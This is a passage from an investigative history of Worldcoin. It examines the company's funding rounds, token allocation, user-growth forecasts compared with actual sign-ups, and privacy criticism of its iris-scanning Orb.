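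Blania was angrier about the suggestion that Worldcoin had targeted the poor. He told CoinDesk that more than half of Worldcoin's users at the time came from richer countries such as Norway and Finland. He also said the company had deliberately tested the Orb in rich and poor places, hot and cold climates, and cities and rural areas.

The company's own figures make the first claim hard to believe. In October 2021 it had about 130,000 sign-ups. A single operator in Indonesia had brought in more than 30,000 of them, and the operator in Chile more than 18,000. For Norway, Finland and similar countries to make up half of the total, they would have needed about 65,000 of the remaining 82,000, leaving only about 17,000 for countries such as Kenya and Sudan. Yet the company boasted that one Kenyan operator signed up 300 to 400 people at each event and that people in Sudan waited up to three hours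 for a scan. Counting Chile as a richer country, as the World Bank does, would make Blania's claim more plausible but still unlikely.

He was talking about April 2022, when the total was approaching half a million, so the balance could have shifted over the winter. If it did, it had shifted back by shortly before the 2023 launch, when the network had almost 2 million sign-ups, "largely in the Global South," according to The Block's *Inside Sam Altman's Worldcoin and its quest to catalog all humans*. Blania's claim also fits poorly with Worldcoin's 2022 statement to BuzzFeed News that it had always tried to test in a set of countries that represented the whole world. Most of the world's people live in poorer countries, so a representative test would have found most of its users there.

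## The investors and the two disclosures of 2021

Altman was Worldcoin's first investor. By June 2021 the company had also raised money from the venture arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Andreessen Horowitz, and Day One Ventures, whose founder Masha Bucher had helped Blania in 2019. Bloomberg put the amount at about $25 million.

In October Worldcoin again announced that it had raised $25 million, this time giving a valuation of $1 billion and a much longer list of investors. It was almost certainly the same money. The investors newly named in VentureBeat included Digital Currency Group, a large cryptocurrency company; the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed about a year later. Two other individual investors, Jesse Walden and Denis Nazarov, had worked at a16z. If everyone invested at the $1 billion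 valuation, they got 2.5 percent of the company for their $25 million. Worldcoin had 70 employees and about 30 Orbs at the time, and it had not yet launched its currency.

There is little sign that Worldcoin raised a small seed round before its first large one, as startups often do. Architect Partners' *Weekly Crypto Financing Snapshot* (2023) counted $240 million raised by May 2023, the exact sum of the three announced rounds. TIME later gave a total of $244 million. The extra $4 million could be a seed round or Altman's own first investment, or it could come from rounding.

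Andreessen Horowitz said little at the time about why it had invested. It didn't respond to Bloomberg in June 2021 and declined to comment to BuzzFeed News the following April. Its partner Chris Dixon came closest to explaining the investment in 2021, in a remark to Forbes about proof of personhood. The firm now talks mostly about AI. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz said on its podcast in April 2026 that a network of humans would be "this incredibly important thing" in a world of AI, according to StationLM's transcript, *Alex Blania on Proof of Human and Building World's Identity Network* (2026). Dixon's remark is better evidence of what the firm was thinking in 2021.

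Blania told TIME that most people, including some Silicon Valley investors, called the founders stupid, crazy or insane until ChatGPT came out. Worldcoin had nevertheless raised about $125 million by March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, though many investors may well have turned him down. In *Silicon Valley is backing a new cryptocurrency*, Morris (2021) described investors as quick to back Altman and attributed much of their support to his record, which included early investments in Airbnb, Reddit, Pinterest and Instacart.

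### Series A, Series B or token sale

Worldcoin raised another $100 million in March 2022, from a16z and Khosla Ventures, at a $3 billion valuation. In May 2023 it raised $115 million more in a round led by Blockchain Capital.

Accounts differ on which round was the Series A. VentureBeat listed a16z as the lead investor in the Series A in October 2021, and Garfinkle also dates Day One's Series A investment to that year. But Blania told CoinDesk in 2023 that the company had not yet completed its Series A when MIT Technology Review published its investigation in April 2022.

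The 2022 round is the most confusing because sources describe it differently. Schwartz called it a Series B, which normally means a sale of shares. Architect Partners called it an initial coin offering, and CryptoSlate called it a private token sale in *Here's why the creepy Worldcoin project raised $100 million*. An initial coin offering is usually open to the public, so if the investors were buying tokens, "private token sale" is the better description.

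Blania may have been thinking of the 2022 money, some of which could have arrived after the announcement, or he may have misremembered. Series A is the better label for the 2021 round because it was the one used at the time. That label weakens his defense, because he mentioned the Series A to show how young the company was. The sign-up event in Gunungguruh, the Indonesian village in the investigation, took place in December 2021, two months after the company announced that round.

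### What the investors stood to gain

Blania told BuzzFeed News that Worldcoin expected to make most of its money from a rise in the price of its own currency, though he didn't rule out charging for identity checks. Investors therefore had reason to want tokens as well as shares. The Block reported that the company planned to sell equity in its 2023 round along with token warrants, which give investors a right to tokens later.

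The company originally planned to create 10 billion tokens. Blania said 8 billion would go to users and 2 billion (20 percent) to investors and a future foundation, according to CoinDesk's *Worldcoin, Now Valued at $1B, Has Grand Plans* (2021). *Crypto project Worldcoin wants to give you coins* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2021) described that 20 percent as paying for Orb production and early development.

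The users' share of eight billion tokens came to about one for each person on earth. In late 2021 Worldcoin was offering new members 25 tokens each. At that rate the share would have run out after 320 million people, so the grants had to shrink as the network grew. Blania told CoinDesk that they were worth roughly $200 for the earliest members and would fall to $10 for later ones. Members would receive 10 percent immediately and the rest over two years.

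By 2025 the users' share had fallen to 75 percent. TIME reported that the other 25 percent was for Tools for Humanity's investors and staff, including Blania and Altman. These insiders' share grew by more than the five percentage points that users lost, because the original 20 percent had also covered the foundation. Blania seems to have forgotten the change, since he said in Bankless' *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025) that about 75 percent had been meant for users from the beginning.

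TIME estimated that all the tokens were worth $12 billion, which made the insiders' quarter worth $3 billion on paper, about 12 times the total the company had raised. They couldn't have sold it all for that much, because a large sale would have pushed the price down. Blania told TIME he was "really excited to make a lot of money."

### Bloomberg's story and the October launch

On June 29, 2021, Bloomberg published details of Worldcoin that its reporters had uncovered. Altman and Blania agreed to talk only after the reporters contacted them, while the company was still preparing a formal unveiling. A job advertisement had already revealed some of the plan. Blania was cautious about Worldcoin's prospects, saying the company was evaluating what it might take to get cryptocurrency to as many people as possible one day.

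The next day Altman wrote on Twitter that the team would talk about the project "when they're ready," which he hoped would be soon. On October 21, Worldcoin presented the Orb by name, with photographs and results from its tests. The company had signed up 130,000 people, and 25 operators were using about 30 Orbs in 12 countries across Africa, Asia, Europe and South America. It also described a payment app and said its currency would run on top of Ethereum.

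The delay turned out to be good for publicity. Bitcoin was worth about $35,000 when Bloomberg's story appeared and reached a record of almost $67,000 in the week of the launch.

But Worldcoin soon became wary of the press again. In January 2022 Misha Wilcockson, its interim head of marketing and communications, told operators that the company didn't want much media attention until more Orbs were available and people could use the token. She thought publicity during the tests would invite more criticism, according to messages seen by BuzzFeed News.

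### A billion users in two years

In October 2021 Worldcoin sounded far more ambitious than Blania had in June. It said more than a billion people would join within two years if it kept to its current path. It planned to distribute 4,000 new Orbs a month after an initial ramp-up. It also said the average operator had signed up about 700 people per Orb per week.

After m months of full production, there would be 4,000m Orbs. The number would grow steadily from almost nothing, so the average over the whole period would be half that, or 2,000m. Total sign-ups would be:

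2,000m × 3,030 × m ≈ 6.1 million × m²

The total would reach a billion in just under 13 months, giving the factory most of a year to increase production. By then the company would have about 51,000 Orbs and be signing up 36 million people a week.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 700 sign-ups per Orb per week was already doubtful. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that 60,000 people had signed up in the previous four weeks, which comes to 500 per Orb per week. BuzzFeed News later found that 500 was also the usual target, and that operators who exceeded 700 for two weeks in a row could earn an extra Orb. Worldcoin had based its forecast on a rate that it treated as exceptional. Even at 500 a week per Orb, the network would have reached a billion sign-ups in about 15 months, well within two years.

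The lack of Orbs did far more damage. Blania told CoinDesk that a "very big international manufacturer" would make them in Germany, with production increasing from November. In early December he told operators that the number in use was still 30. The network had grown to 230,000 people, so each Orb was signing up people at about the same rate as before. Worldcoin had been adding 15,000 people a week before the October launch. From then until July 2023, when the total was about 2 million, it added an average of 20,000 a week.

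Supply was still a problem in July 2025, when Blania told Bankless that the company had only 200 Orbs in the United States and couldn't make them fast enough. He graded the company's operations B to C and said the rollout could have been much faster. He gave the original thesis and strategy an A plus.

More Orbs alone wouldn't have met the forecast, which also assumed that each new Orb would attract as many people as the first few. TIME reported that a couple of dozen Orbs had been available in South Korea since 2023 and had verified about 55,000 people by the spring of 2025. Even if all those Orbs had arrived at the very end of 2023, they would have averaged only about 35 people each per week. Tools for Humanity planned to verify another million Koreans in a year with 250 Orbs, or 77 people per Orb per week, about a ninth of the 2021 figure.

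South Korea is only one country, and a fairly rich one, but there were good reasons to expect demand per Orb to fall. The first operators could choose the busiest places and offer the largest rewards. Later ones would have to find people who had not yet joined and offer them less. The reward mattered a great deal. Even in 2025, Blania estimated that more than half of new users came for it.

Governments slowed the project too. By April 2022 Worldcoin had stopped operating in several countries, including Zimbabwe, France and Ghana, partly because of difficulties with local rules and customs. It stayed out of the United States until 2025 because, Blania said on Bankless, it was wary of the financial regulator's attitude to cryptocurrency under the previous administration. Falling cryptocurrency prices and bad press also prolonged the test phase, according to Schwartz.

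In a 2022 interview, Blania still saw a possible path to a billion users within three years, according to Buteau's collection of his remarks. Worldcoin had 12 million verified users in May 2025 and about 14 million that July. The two-year forecast was therefore far too high, whether counted from the announcement in 2021 or from the token's launch in July 2023.

Birchall reported that the total was nearly 18 million by June 2026, less than 2 percent of the forecast. The network had grown by about 6 million people in a year, and at that pace it would take more than 160 years to reach a billion.

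### The reaction in 2021

CoinDesk described the press reaction to Bloomberg's story as critical. Morris thought Worldcoin stood out even in the "Wild West crypto world" and warned that scanning irises had substantial privacy implications. In October, Blania was still denying a rumor that the rapper Azealia Banks represented the company.

The best-known critic after the October launch was Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had exposed mass surveillance by the United States government. "Don't catalogue eyeballs," he wrote when Altman presented the project. He opposed any use of biometrics because "the human body is not a ticket-punch." The Conversation article that quoted this line also warned that a person can replace a stolen passport but not an iris.

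Worldcoin answered that it stored only the iris code, then called an IrisHash, not the photograph. It said it didn't connect the code to anyone's payments or ask for names. Blania added that zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove something without revealing the information behind it, would keep users' details private.

The first part of this answer was probably untrue during the tests. Worldcoin had signed up 230,000 people by early December, so many of the almost half a million scans it was storing by April 2022 probably dated from 2021.

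Even if Worldcoin had deleted every photograph, Snowden's objection would have stood, because the codes exist to recognize the same person later, and a database of them still works as a catalogue of eyeballs. The name IrisHash was also misleading. A cryptographic hash normally changes completely if the input changes slightly, but two photographs of one iris always differ a little, so their codes have to remain similar enough to compare. Citation Needed noted in 2023 that the company had switched to "IrisCode" and removed most references to hashes from its website.

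The company cannot easily give up this catalogue. TIME found in 2025 that people could delete the code on their phones but not the encrypted codes derived from it, so an Orb would still recognize them. Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer, said that full deletion would allow people to sell their tokens, erase their records and sign up again. He was right, which means Snowden was objecting to something the system needs in order to work.

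Supporters could point out that people get used to biometrics. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled that Apple's Face ID worried a United States senator in 2017 and was routine for many iPhone users four years later. But Face ID does no one-to-many matching, so nothing has to leave the phone. Blania made this distinction himself on the a16z podcast in 2026.

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist who wrote one of the first papers on proof of personhood, told BuzzFeed News in 2022 that a giant central database of irises and codes was a massive invasion of privacy. Worldcoin replied that, by this standard, the United Nations and India's Aadhaar program were also invading people's privacy. Those programs also had critics. A month before Worldcoin's October 2021 launch, aid agencies had objected to the UN's use of eye scans to distribute food to Syrian refugees in Jordan.

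Tools for Humanity now protects the codes better by splitting each one into pieces held by separate organizations, including universities, which must work together to check a new person. None of them holds a complete code, so a thief would have to break into several of them. The catalogue is much safer as a result, but it still exists. Trevor Traina, the company's chief business officer, admitted to Birchall that it had struggled at first to explain its safeguards, but some of the best ones didn't yet exist in 2021.

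In late 2023, Blania recalled that Altman had feared indifference most. By then people had been arguing about the Orb for two years, and the memory would have been comforting. Worldcoin had little reason to worry about being ignored in 2021, when critics were attacking it and 15,000 people were joining every week. Indifference became a more serious problem later. In 2025, TIME's reporter saw eight Orbs sitting idle at a shop in central Seoul while most passers-by looked puzzled and walked on.
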